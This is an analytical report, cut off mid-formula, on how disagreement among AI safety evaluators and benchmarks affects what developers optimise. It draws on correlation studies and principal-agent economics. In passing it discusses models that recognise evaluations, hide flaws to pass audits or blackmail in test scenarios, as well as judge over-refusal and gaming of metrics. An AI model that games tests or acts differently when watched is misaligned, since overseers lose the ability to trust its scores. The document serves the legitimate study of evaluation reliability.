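# How disagreement among AI safety evaluators shapes what developers optimize

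## Who tests frontier AI models, and three predictions about the effect

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Before releasing a new model, the leading developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or deceiving the people supervising it. Outsiders test the models too. An evaluator is any organization that tests or grades a developer's models or safety practices, whether the developer hired it, a government set it up or it appointed itself. A metric is the number, grade or pass mark that an evaluator produces.

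A developer in late 2026 faces many evaluators. They measure different things and sometimes disagree, and none has final authority. The developer could make its models safer, try to raise its scores without making the models safer, or look for a more lenient evaluator.

### Five kinds of evaluator

The evaluators fall into five kinds, on quite different terms.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | Does the developer know the test beforehand? | What a bad result costs |
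|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The developer | The developer | Yes | Extra safeguards or a delay, under the developer's own rules |
| Contracted tester | The developer | The developer, donors, or both | In outline | Unwelcome findings, which the developer may not publish in full |
| Government institute | The government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | In part | Repairs before release; possibly official displeasure |
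| Public benchmark | Anyone who wants to run it | Its makers and whoever runs it | Usually, often down to the questions | A lower place in a public ranking |
| Company-level index | Its publisher | Its publisher | The criteria, but not their weights | Bad press |

In-house teams put the most effort into testing, and they can build tests that outsiders can't. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, its flagship at the time of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), on twenty problems from its own research and engineering that had each held up senior staff for a day or more. But the developer also decides what a bad result means. Meta found that its model Muse Spark, without safeguards, met Meta's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It added safeguards, judged the remaining risk moderate or lower, and went ahead. That may well have been the right decision, but the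 same company set the threshold, ran the test and judged the fix. Companies can also change their own rules. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if a model approached a danger threshold.

Contracted testers are outside organizations, mostly small, that a developer invites in. Apollo Research, which specializes in deception by AI models, has worked on recent models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Irregular tests hacking ability. Developers often pay these testers. Google DeepMind does, and says the payment does not depend on their conclusions. When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about its testers' independence, OpenAI listed three that had no financial ties to it: two government institutes and METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do on their own. The list did not include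 Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, which tests for biological risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each make the final decision about what goes into the documents they publish with a model, but testers can sometimes publish separately. METR published its own report after OpenAI had reviewed it, and wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions.

Access gives developers more influence over testers than money does. Some testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed this to the voluntary nature of testing: "you have to stay on their good side." *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often decline to promise that they won't train on a tester's material, so a test may be new to a company's models only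 the first time it is used. Google DeepMind says it does not log what outside testers type in or what the model answers.

The most relevant government institutes here are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the White House said it had finished a broader voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know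 the details. This is a bad arrangement for anyone worried about developers preparing for the test, because those companies can see a standard that is hidden from the public.

The consequences of a bad result from a government tester are hard to determine. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American testers have found problems that developers then fixed before release. Formally, the developers could have ignored these problems. But governments have other powers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's model Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, citing national security. This gives developers a reason to take government testers seriously even when testing is optional.

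A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run on any model they can reach. Stanford University's HELM Safety measures, among other things, how well models resist harmful requests, and Cybench tests them on hacking puzzles. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they become less informative as scores approach the maximum. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% on a 35-puzzle subset of Cybench with one attempt per puzzle, and Anthropic says the newest models have exhausted nearly all tests of this type.

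Some indices grade companies as a whole. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates companies' published plans for managing risk. A developer can't keep itself out of an index, though it can refuse to fill in the questionnaire, as four of the nine did. Nearly all of the institute's indicators carry over from one edition to the next, but each expert chooses how to weight them, so developers know the indicators but not their weights. The penalty for a poor grade is press coverage such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and no model's release depends on the grade.

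Buck, of the research group Redwood Research, distinguishes evaluators that generate facts by running tests from those that analyze evidence others produced. The indices are in the second group. Much of the Future of Life Institute's evidence comes from the companies' own documents, and some comes from public benchmarks, including HELM Safety. Two evaluators can therefore seem independent but rely on the same source.

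### Goodhart's law and gaming

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, managers at a call center might notice that their best staff finish calls quickly and start paying a bonus for short calls. Some employees study the products harder, and others begin cutting off difficult callers. Average call length falls either way. Short calls were a sign of good service before the bonus, but they stop being one because cutting callers off is easier than serving them well.

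Cutting off callers is gaming, which means improving a metric without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. Gaming can be hard to recognize in AI. While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to selectively weaken its hacking skills. Suppose a model trained this way does worse on hacking tests. The same score could mean that the model can no longer hack, which is a real safety improvement, or that it only fails at tasks resembling the tests, in which case someone has gamed the metric, perhaps unintentionally.

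Divergence means that different evaluators give different results for the same model or company. It allows evaluator shopping, in which a developer chooses only the evaluator that gives the most favorable result, or publishes only that result. Whether this helps the developer depends on the aggregation rule, which determines which results matter. The developer may need a pass from any one evaluator, a high enough average, or a pass from every evaluator.

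This rule strongly affects how often an unsafe model gets through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single evaluator wrongly passes an unsafe model 20% of the time. With three such evaluators whose errors are independent, the model gets through 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if the developer needs all three passes, but about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³) if any one pass is enough. If their errors are perfectly correlated, meaning that they all miss the same flaws, the figure is 20% under either rule and the extra evaluators make no difference. In practice there is seldom a written rule, and customers, journalists and officials each apply their own.

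### Three predictions and a fourth possibility

Many people expect developers to settle for the easiest standard available. Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. (An auditor is an evaluator that checks a developer against a standard and issues a conclusion others rely on.) Avani Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the agreement does not define who qualifies, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would presumably gain from stricter qualifications, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it. A strict audit takes longer, costs more and is more likely to find something embarrassing. If customers can't tell a strict audit from a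 lax one, the careful developer has paid more for a certificate that looks the same to them.

An auditor with only a few very large clients can't easily risk losing one, so competition may push it into catering, which means loosening its standards to win or keep clients. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* predicts that if developers choose their own auditors, a race to the bottom will lower both audit costs and safety. The race ends in lowest-common-denominator compliance, where the developer does only what the least demanding acceptable evaluator requires. These predictions assume that the developer can choose its evaluator and that the audience doesn't look closely. They apply much better to hired auditors than to a benchmark that any critic can run.

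A gloomier view is that strictness hardly matters, because developers will game whatever evaluators measure. Apollo Research lists Goodhart's law among the limits of evaluations and expects developers to train their systems, directly or indirectly, to pass the tests. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies could be training on it. The models could also be very good, and it's impossible to tell which explanation is right from the score alone.

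The strongest version of this view doesn't require developers to cheat. Suppose a developer trains several candidate models, tests them all, and releases one that passes. Some candidates pass because they are safe, but others may pass because they are good at hiding their problems, and repeating the same tests can't distinguish the two. Apollo Research calls this overfitting to audits, and thinks that broader test suites can reduce the problem but never remove it. Chan adds that models increasingly learn to recognize evaluations, so testers can't be sure how they behave at other times. If that is right, adding an evaluator mostly gives developers another set of tests to optimize for.

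Apollo Research wants more auditors because they provide defense in depth. When several independent audits each have gaps, a danger goes undetected only if all of them miss it, and this is less likely the less their methods have in common. The argument can be extended from catching flaws to changing developers' incentives. Memorizing the answers to a biology quiz doesn't help a model when a human expert spends a week trying to trick it. Each additional kind of test takes the developer more work to game, and at some point the easiest way to pass them all may be to make the model robustly safe, so that it behaves safely even on tests and in situations the developer did not prepare for.

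Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it is hardly a neutral advocate, but it attaches demanding conditions. It says that regulators should choose the auditors, and that auditors should withhold some tests from developers and use them sparingly, because even a secret test influences which models developers keep if everyone keeps using it. Under these conditions, its two positions are compatible. Overlap protects against accidental misses even without them, but it protects against deliberate or unwitting gaming only to the extent that developers can't predict the tests.

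The independence of these checks is doubtful. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use virology questions from SecureBio in their in-house assessments, and SecureBio also examines OpenAI's models from outside, so what looks like a second opinion on biological risk partly repeats the first. Brundage and colleagues also favor layered checks, like those in food safety and aviation. But they take a warning from penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a client's computer systems, that an adaptive attacker can find the hole in each layer and get through them all. A developer that trains against every test it knows about is rather like that attacker.

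Conflicting signals may also weaken the pressure on developers to do anything. Brundage and colleagues come close to making this point when they complain that evaluators use different threat models and scoring rules, which leaves outsiders without consistent signals about risk. A customer who hears that a model passed one test and failed another might reasonably decide that the experts don't know, and buy on price. Developers can encourage this doubt. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, an index, at first rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, and that some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the index less credible. An evaluator that treats nondisclosure as failure lets insiders say it has no idea what is going on, but one that guesses generously gives developers with something to hide a reason to say nothing. When results are this easy to dismiss,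 developers have little reason to improve their scores, even by gaming the tests.

These possibilities would have different observable effects. If developers seek the easiest standard, they should shift toward lenient evaluators and drop demanding ones. If they game the tests, their scores should rise on familiar tests but stall on held-out ones. If overlap works, held-out scores should rise too, most of all for the developers facing the most varied tests. If conflicting signals weaken the pressure on developers, a bad result should have little effect, especially when another evaluator has just published a good one.

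### Why other industries come into it

Those traces are hard to find by studying AI developers alone. There are few developers, they mostly volunteer for outside testing, and their models change so quickly that nobody can say what a given company would have done under fewer evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. The biggest problem is that there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is to check the scores against. Older industries have many more firms, decades of records, and often an outcome that can be observed whatever the evaluators said, such as whether a bond defaults.

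Some audit scandals are not useful precedents because they involved evaluators that depended on the company under evaluation, rather than evaluators that disagreed. Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, and two crashes killed 346 people. Arthur Andersen earned about $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for auditing before the energy company collapsed. A fair comparison needs several evaluators judging the same thing and an outcome measured independently of them. It should also resemble AI in who picks and pays the evaluators, how much the firm knows about the test beforehand, and how the evaluators' verdicts are combined. A finding from an industry where firms need only one evaluator's approval may reverse where they need every evaluator's approval.

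Unlike a bond being rated, an AI model might behave better while it is being evaluated, and its training could teach it to do so without anyone at the company intending it. Even a close match leaves out this difference, so evidence about it has to come from experiments on machine-learning systems.

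## How far AI safety evaluations disagree

If safety evaluations disagree only slightly, developers gain little by choosing which one to optimize for. Researchers usually measure disagreement by running the same models through several tests and comparing the rankings. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Spearman's and Kendall's versions use different formulas but the same scale. Kendall's W measures agreement among three or more rankings and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every test gives the same order.

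### Twelve models on four tests

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending emails or running code. In May 2026, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks. AgentHarm asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target and counts how often it breaks ethical or legal rules to hit it. These are the unsafe rates for five of the models:

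| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 had the worst results on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the best on AgentDojo. Across the four tests, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time.

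Four unrelated rankings give a W of about 0.25 on average, not 0, because with m tests and no ties, the average Spearman correlation between pairs of tests is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2. Taken at face value, these tests agreed a little less than unrelated rankings typically would.

The exact figure is uncertain, though. Li and colleagues computed W on the eleven models with complete results, and ten of those scored zero on InjecAgent, so that test barely ranks them. Recalculating W from the published scores, which are rounded, gives 0.15 or 0.19, depending on how ties are treated. Neither value is statistically significant, but modest agreement would not be significant in a panel this small either. W would have to reach about 0.46, equivalent to an average correlation of nearly 0.3, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

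Most of the disagreement comes from AgentDojo, which tends to rank the models in the opposite order from the other three tests. Reversing only its ranking would raise the recalculated W from 0.19 to about 0.56, which would be significant, so the disagreement isn't random. Li and colleagues attribute the reversed order to highly capable agents following all instructions, including the attacker's. They also show that the models rank similarly in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces (Kendall correlations of 0.76 to 0.92), so the ranking isn't noise. But a systematic scoring mistake would look equally consistent, and a 100% success rate for attacks against three leading models is surprising enough to need replication.

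### Scope, measurement and weight

Research on company ratings offers a useful way to sort the causes of disagreement. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, separates three reasons why agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues disagree so much about the same company. Scope divergence arises when one agency counts something, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. Measurement divergence arises when agencies assess the same thing with different indicators, such as staff turnover or lawsuits for the treatment of workers. Weight divergence arises when they attach different importance to the same things. In the published version, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

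Those categories also apply to AI, but the percentages don't, and no comparable calculation seems to exist for AI. The four agent benchmarks differ mainly in scope, since refusing to commit fraud and ignoring a malicious email are different skills. They also differ in measurement. AgentDojo checks what happened in a simulated environment, while ODCV-Bench uses a panel of AI models to judge how badly the agent behaved.

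Some evaluations differ in scope by design. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalize it for turning down harmless ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that models that do well on refusal benchmarks tend to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks. This disagreement is useful because a developer that made its model refuse everything would fail the over-refusal benchmarks.

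### Tests that share a label

If scope explained all the disagreement, tests of the same property would agree. Desai and colleagues checked this in September 2026 with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's makers said it measured. They excluded four that barely separated the models and four whose rankings depended heavily on answer format, leaving 48.

Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, consistently ranked the models alike, but benchmarks for the same safety property often didn't. Many correlations between different tests of refusal, of bias, or of the ability to detect unsafe content were close to zero or negative. The pattern also appeared in individual answers. Desai and colleagues tried to predict which questions each model would get right, assuming either that one underlying ability applied to both tests in a pair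 or that each test had its own. Assuming separate abilities improved the predictions slightly, and the improvement was nearly three times as large for pairs of tests of the same safety property as for pairs of tests of the same capability.

Reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests, which suggests that capability tests agree partly because they all measure some general ability. The safety groups were also broad. One included both a benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset", so some of the apparent disagreement among safety tests may arise because tests in the same group cover different things.

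Still, two of their results are hard to explain by scope. Tests of gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed better than tests of gender bias from different benchmarks. And in a comparison covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks' both using an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) predicted their similarity better than their measuring the same thing. Once the analysis accounted for shared AI judging, measuring the same thing no longer predicted greater similarity.

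A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. BBQ is a set of questions about social bias. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly, and accuracy on BBQ correlates better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias test whose results developers report in recent commercial model releases.

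### The same test, different results

A model can receive different scores on the same test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results from 635 AI benchmarks, not all of them about safety. They found 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same model on the same metric, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5%. Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%, so the rate of disagreement depends heavily on what is counted. A bigger obstacle to measuring disagreement is that 98.2% of pairs had only one reporting party. A developer that picked a favorable setup for one of these would face no conflicting score from another organization.

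Some of these differences come from scoring rules. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which a model names the hacking group behind an attack. Llama 3.3 got 22 of 50 questions exactly right, or 44%. Also counting plausible answers, such as a closely related group, raised its score to 70% on the same set of answers. The test's makers released both scoring rules without making either official.

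AI judges add another source of variation. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded them under twelve differently worded instructions that all used the same definition of harm. The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the instructions. Small changes in wording, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator", affected the results more than changes in the method of judging did.

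The rankings changed much less than the scores. The average Kendall correlation between rankings under different instructions was 0.89. DeepSeek V3 always ranked least safe and MiniMax M2 nearly always ranked safest, while the order of the models in the middle varied. In a second experiment with three judges, the average correlation fell to 0.74, but each judge had its own set of instructions, so it's impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the judges themselves.

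The effect of rewording the judge's instructions also depended on the type of harm. The harmful rate changed by up to 39.6 percentage points for copyright, presumably because people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of protected text does harm. It changed by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. The wording therefore made little difference in this experiment for the dangers that most worry frontier developers, though it could still decide a close comparison.

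In other studies, swapping judges hardly affected rankings. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), Claude and Gemini judges separately graded 15,822 responses to a Bengali benchmark, and their rankings of the models correlated at 0.98. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how models handle physical risks, replacing the judge changed no model's score by more than 1.5 points and reordered only models that were nearly tied.

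*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports that two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed on only 67% of 3,534 clinical answers, which is not much better than chance given how often each used each label. GPT-5.4-nano marked 1,147 answers unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 marked safe, while the reverse happened 15 times. The gap between the judges' unsafe rates was 54 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and about 5 points for Grok 4.3. Because the gap differed between models, the choice of judge could easily change which model looked safer.

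*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges and found them more reliable on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly accepted it. Haiku was applying a stricter standard, not misreading the answers, and the instructions hadn't specified which standard to use.

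Weak models cause a further problem because their answers can be neither harmful nor clear refusals. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Shaik, Li and Luo studied 26 small models and compared two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on 16 of them. On HarmBench, GPT-4o labeled 55% of the answers ambiguous and Llama 47%. The judges gave the same label to three out of four answers, and only 4% were labeled harmful by one judge and safe by the other.

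But someone has to decide how to score ambiguous answers. Shaik and colleagues tried counting them as harmful, as safe, and as something in between, and also tried leaving them out. Across these options, the gap between a model's highest and lowest rank averaged 7.4 places when GPT-4o labeled the answers and 4.5 when Llama did. On a set of short, blatantly harmful requests, where few answers were ambiguous, the gap was about one place with either judge. These results are evidence about the scoring rule more than about the judges, since the researchers didn't report how much the ranking changes when one judge replaces the other.

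### How much each failure counts

The weight given to each failure has received the least attention. According to Li and colleagues, only two of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they cataloged give more weight to more severe failures. On the others, an agent may lose as many points for sending an unnecessary notification as for transferring $10,000 to the wrong account. Two benchmarks with this flaw could still agree perfectly with each other.

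The closest experiment comes from coding. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares eight AI systems that appear on two leaderboards for speeding up software. The leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 possible pairs in opposite order, and their rankings correlated at 0.45. Applying the first benchmark's scoring rule to the second's results raised the correlation to 0.76, so much of the disagreement came from the scoring rules rather than from what the systems produced. However, applying the second benchmark's rule to the first's results reduced agreement. Because the comparison covers only eight systems, it supports little beyond caution about scoring rules.

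How experts weight indicators probably matters more for company-level indices, where they combine many indicators into one grade. Two experts could agree on every fact about a company and still grade it differently because one cares more about security and the other about transparency.

### What small panels can show

Many of these comparisons involve fewer than twenty models, and an audit from July 2026 shows how misleading such small samples can be. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models through AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's behavior and says whether the agent acted safely. The first seven models seemed to show a trade-off, because those that avoided harmful tasks on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64).

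The correlation of −0.64 across seven models was not strong evidence that training a model to refuse harmful tasks makes it suspicious of everything. When the panel grew to 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 and found a correlation of at least 0.5, in either direction, in a quarter of them. That is roughly what chance produces when two rankings of seven models are unrelated. With only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

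Even 18 models leave a lot of uncertainty. The threshold is still about 0.47, and leaving out one developer's models at a time moved the estimate between −0.22 and +0.39. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble one another, so the panel provides less independent information than 18 unrelated models would.

Small panels are more useful for refuting claims than for establishing them. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, but on R-Judge it flagged 96% of the harmless records as unsafe, the highest rate of any model. A single reversal that large shows that one score can't stand in for the other. The same is true of Grok 4.20's results in May, which differed from GPT-5.4's by more than sampling error can explain. Neither case is enough to establish how two tests are related across models in general.

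### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

Some disagreement is legitimate, because tests that measure different properties should sometimes rank models differently. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns and which combines five signs that need not correlate with one another. Safety may also combine properties that need not correlate. Other disagreement is error, which occurs when at least one test measures its own target badly.

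A low correlation between two safety tests can mean that the tests are noisy or that they measure different properties. If two tests measure exactly the same property, but each is so noisy that running it twice gives rankings that correlate at only 0.5, the expected correlation between the tests is also about 0.5. This is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities, or 1 × √(0.5 × 0.5). Two perfectly accurate tests of loosely related properties could produce the same figure. More reliable tests would help in the first case, but replacing both tests with one in the second would lose information.

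Rankings can also be unreliable when models score near the top or bottom of a test's scale. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports 19 models scoring between 0.95 and 1.00 on HarmBench. A few answers can reorder models that close together, so a second test might rank them differently even if both tests measure the right thing. At the other end of the scale, ten models tied at zero on InjecAgent.

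High correlations can also mislead. Two benchmarks that use the same AI judge may agree because the judge makes the same errors on both. This agreement would make the results look more trustworthy than they are, and a developer whose model learned to write answers that the judge scores highly could improve on both benchmarks at once.

More informative checks include repeating a test to see how noisy it is, measuring the same property by a different method, and comparing the scores with an outcome from outside the test. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97. The correlation is encouraging because both tests measure whether models go along with harmful requests, but the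 range is wide and both tests used AI graders from OpenAI.

Some errors in safety evaluations can be found without correlating their scores. R-Judge's main score, F1, rewards catching unsafe records but gives no direct credit for recognizing safe ones. If a share p of the records is unsafe, a model that calls every record unsafe scores 2p/(1 + p). In R-Judge, 52.7% of records are unsafe, so that model would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer could therefore outscore them with a model that ignored the records, and the fact that safety has many dimensions doesn't justify that result.

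### Safety scores and general capability

In 2024, *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, warned that developers could present general capability gains as progress on safety, because many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Two years later, that concern looks justified for some tests but too broad for safety benchmarks as a whole. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another, but refusal tests didn't follow that pattern.

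Within a single benchmark, the choice of metric can change how strongly safety results correlate with general knowledge. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge results with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognizing safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. Accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models, so it is another pattern that didn't hold when more models were included.

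Results from outside the four benchmarks were just as mixed. In fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone or leak information, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. The correlation was −0.16 after Wang and colleagues added newer models, bringing the total to 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.34 after a similar expansion. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Models with similar knowledge scores but different developers also differed in safety, which suggests that these tests don't only measure capability.

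A model can also score as safe because it lacks ability. AgentHarm's main score counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may partly explain why a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B ranked first. If a developer made such a model better at using tools without changing how often it refuses harmful tasks, its AgentHarm score would probably get worse. The same improvement in general ability might raise its balanced accuracy on R-Judge. In that case, its two safety scores would move in opposite directions even if the developer had done no safety work.

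## What economic models predict

Economists have long studied what happens when people can't see how well someone does a job and so reward what they can measure. They call the person who wants the work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. Here the agent is the developer, and the principals are the customers, investors and officials who want safe models and learn about safety mainly from evaluators' metrics.

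In these models, whether more evaluators help depends mostly on how their scores are aggregated. Disagreement among evaluators can make gaming less profitable when every score counts, but it inflates the score the public sees when the developer picks that score.

### Measured and unmeasured work

The standard warning about metrics comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Because teachers have limited time, once a school pays them for results in basic skills, an hour spent on writing or curiosity costs them some of the bonus. They therefore spend less time on both, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

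Call the tested skills task 1 and everything else task 2, and suppose that the teacher doesn't mind uncertain pay. The best bonus for each unit of task 1 is then

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the school of a little more effort on task 1 and task 2. C₂₂ measures how quickly task 2 becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome it becomes when the teacher does more of task 1. If the tasks don't compete, C₁₂ is zero and the school should pay a bonus of B₁, the full value of task 1. If the tasks matter equally, the bonus should be half of B₁ when C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, and zero when every hour on one task is an hour lost to the other, so that C₁₂ equals C₂₂.

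Holmstrom and Milgrom model home repairs in which the homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The best contract pays a flat fee, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the builder's effort away from care. This result holds only if the builder will do some work without a bonus and divide that effort between speed and care as the homeowner asks. People disagree about whether AI companies would behave this way, so the result is not enough to conclude that nobody should reward safety scores.

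The diversion of effort is harder to avoid. A developer that moves staff onto a jailbreak benchmark has to take them off other work, probably work that no evaluator measures. Another evaluator can measure some of that work, but this also increases the total reward for measured work, which makes the remaining unmeasured work even less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to assign easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, and to give strong incentives only to those doing the easily measured tasks. A developer could copy this by keeping some safety researchers separate from the teams responsible for scores.

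### Several principals and one agent

In the models so far, one principal sets all the rewards. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies an agent with several principals who each set their own rewards. For example, several levels of government may tax the same firm while trying to influence how much it pollutes. If the principals could get the ideal outcome at the ideal cost by cooperating, they can also get it by acting separately. Otherwise, acting separately generally leads to a worse result than cooperating.

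Avinash Dixit's lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) give a simple formula for how much an agent's rewards shrink when principals set them separately. Suppose each principal cares about a different outcome, and let R be the product of the agent's aversion to risk, the noise in the outcomes, and the rate at which extra effort becomes costly. Principals who set rewards jointly pay the agent a fraction 1/(1 + R) of the value of each extra unit of an outcome. When n principals act separately, the agent's combined reward falls to 1/(1 + nR) of that value. If R is 1, the agent receives half the value under joint action, a third with two separate principals, and a sixth with five.

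The rewards weaken because the principals work against each other. With two principals and R = 1, each pays the agent two-thirds of the value of its own outcome and deducts one-third of the value of the other's. When a principal discourages the agent from working for the other, the agent's job becomes easier, so the agent will accept a lower fixed salary. If the agent doesn't mind risk, or if nobody makes measurement errors, R is zero and the rewards don't weaken.

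This economic model describes safety evaluators poorly. They don't pay the developer a salary, and a cybersecurity tester doesn't mark an AI model down for doing well on someone else's bias test. Dixit shows that incentives recover their full strength if each principal can reward only its own outcome, which is closer to how evaluators behave. The economic model fits the people who use the metrics somewhat better, because their demands can conflict, as when a customer wants an AI model that never refuses and an official wants one that refuses more.

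Models of regulation don't always favor a single principal. *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem* (Carrasco, 2010) models a firm that carries out two projects and can invest beforehand in becoming better at both. A single regulator in charge of both projects takes back so much of the benefit that the firm invests too little. Two regulators with one project each compete for the firm's attention, which gives it stronger incentives and more reason to invest. Carrasco also cites a model by Costa and colleagues in which two principals can do better than one because their strong and opposite biases offset each other. This is an argument for having AI evaluators with different concerns.

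### Why several scores can be harder to game

Strong rewards can still lead to gaming. *Executive Compensation with Environmental and Social Performance* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2025) addresses this in a model of managers whose pay depends on environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores, which often differ between rating agencies.

In the model, a manager decides how much to invest, y, in a goal such as worker safety. Each unit of investment does an amount of good η (the Greek letter eta), and the cost to the company rises with the square of y. Evaluator j publishes the score

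m_j = y(η + ζ_j)

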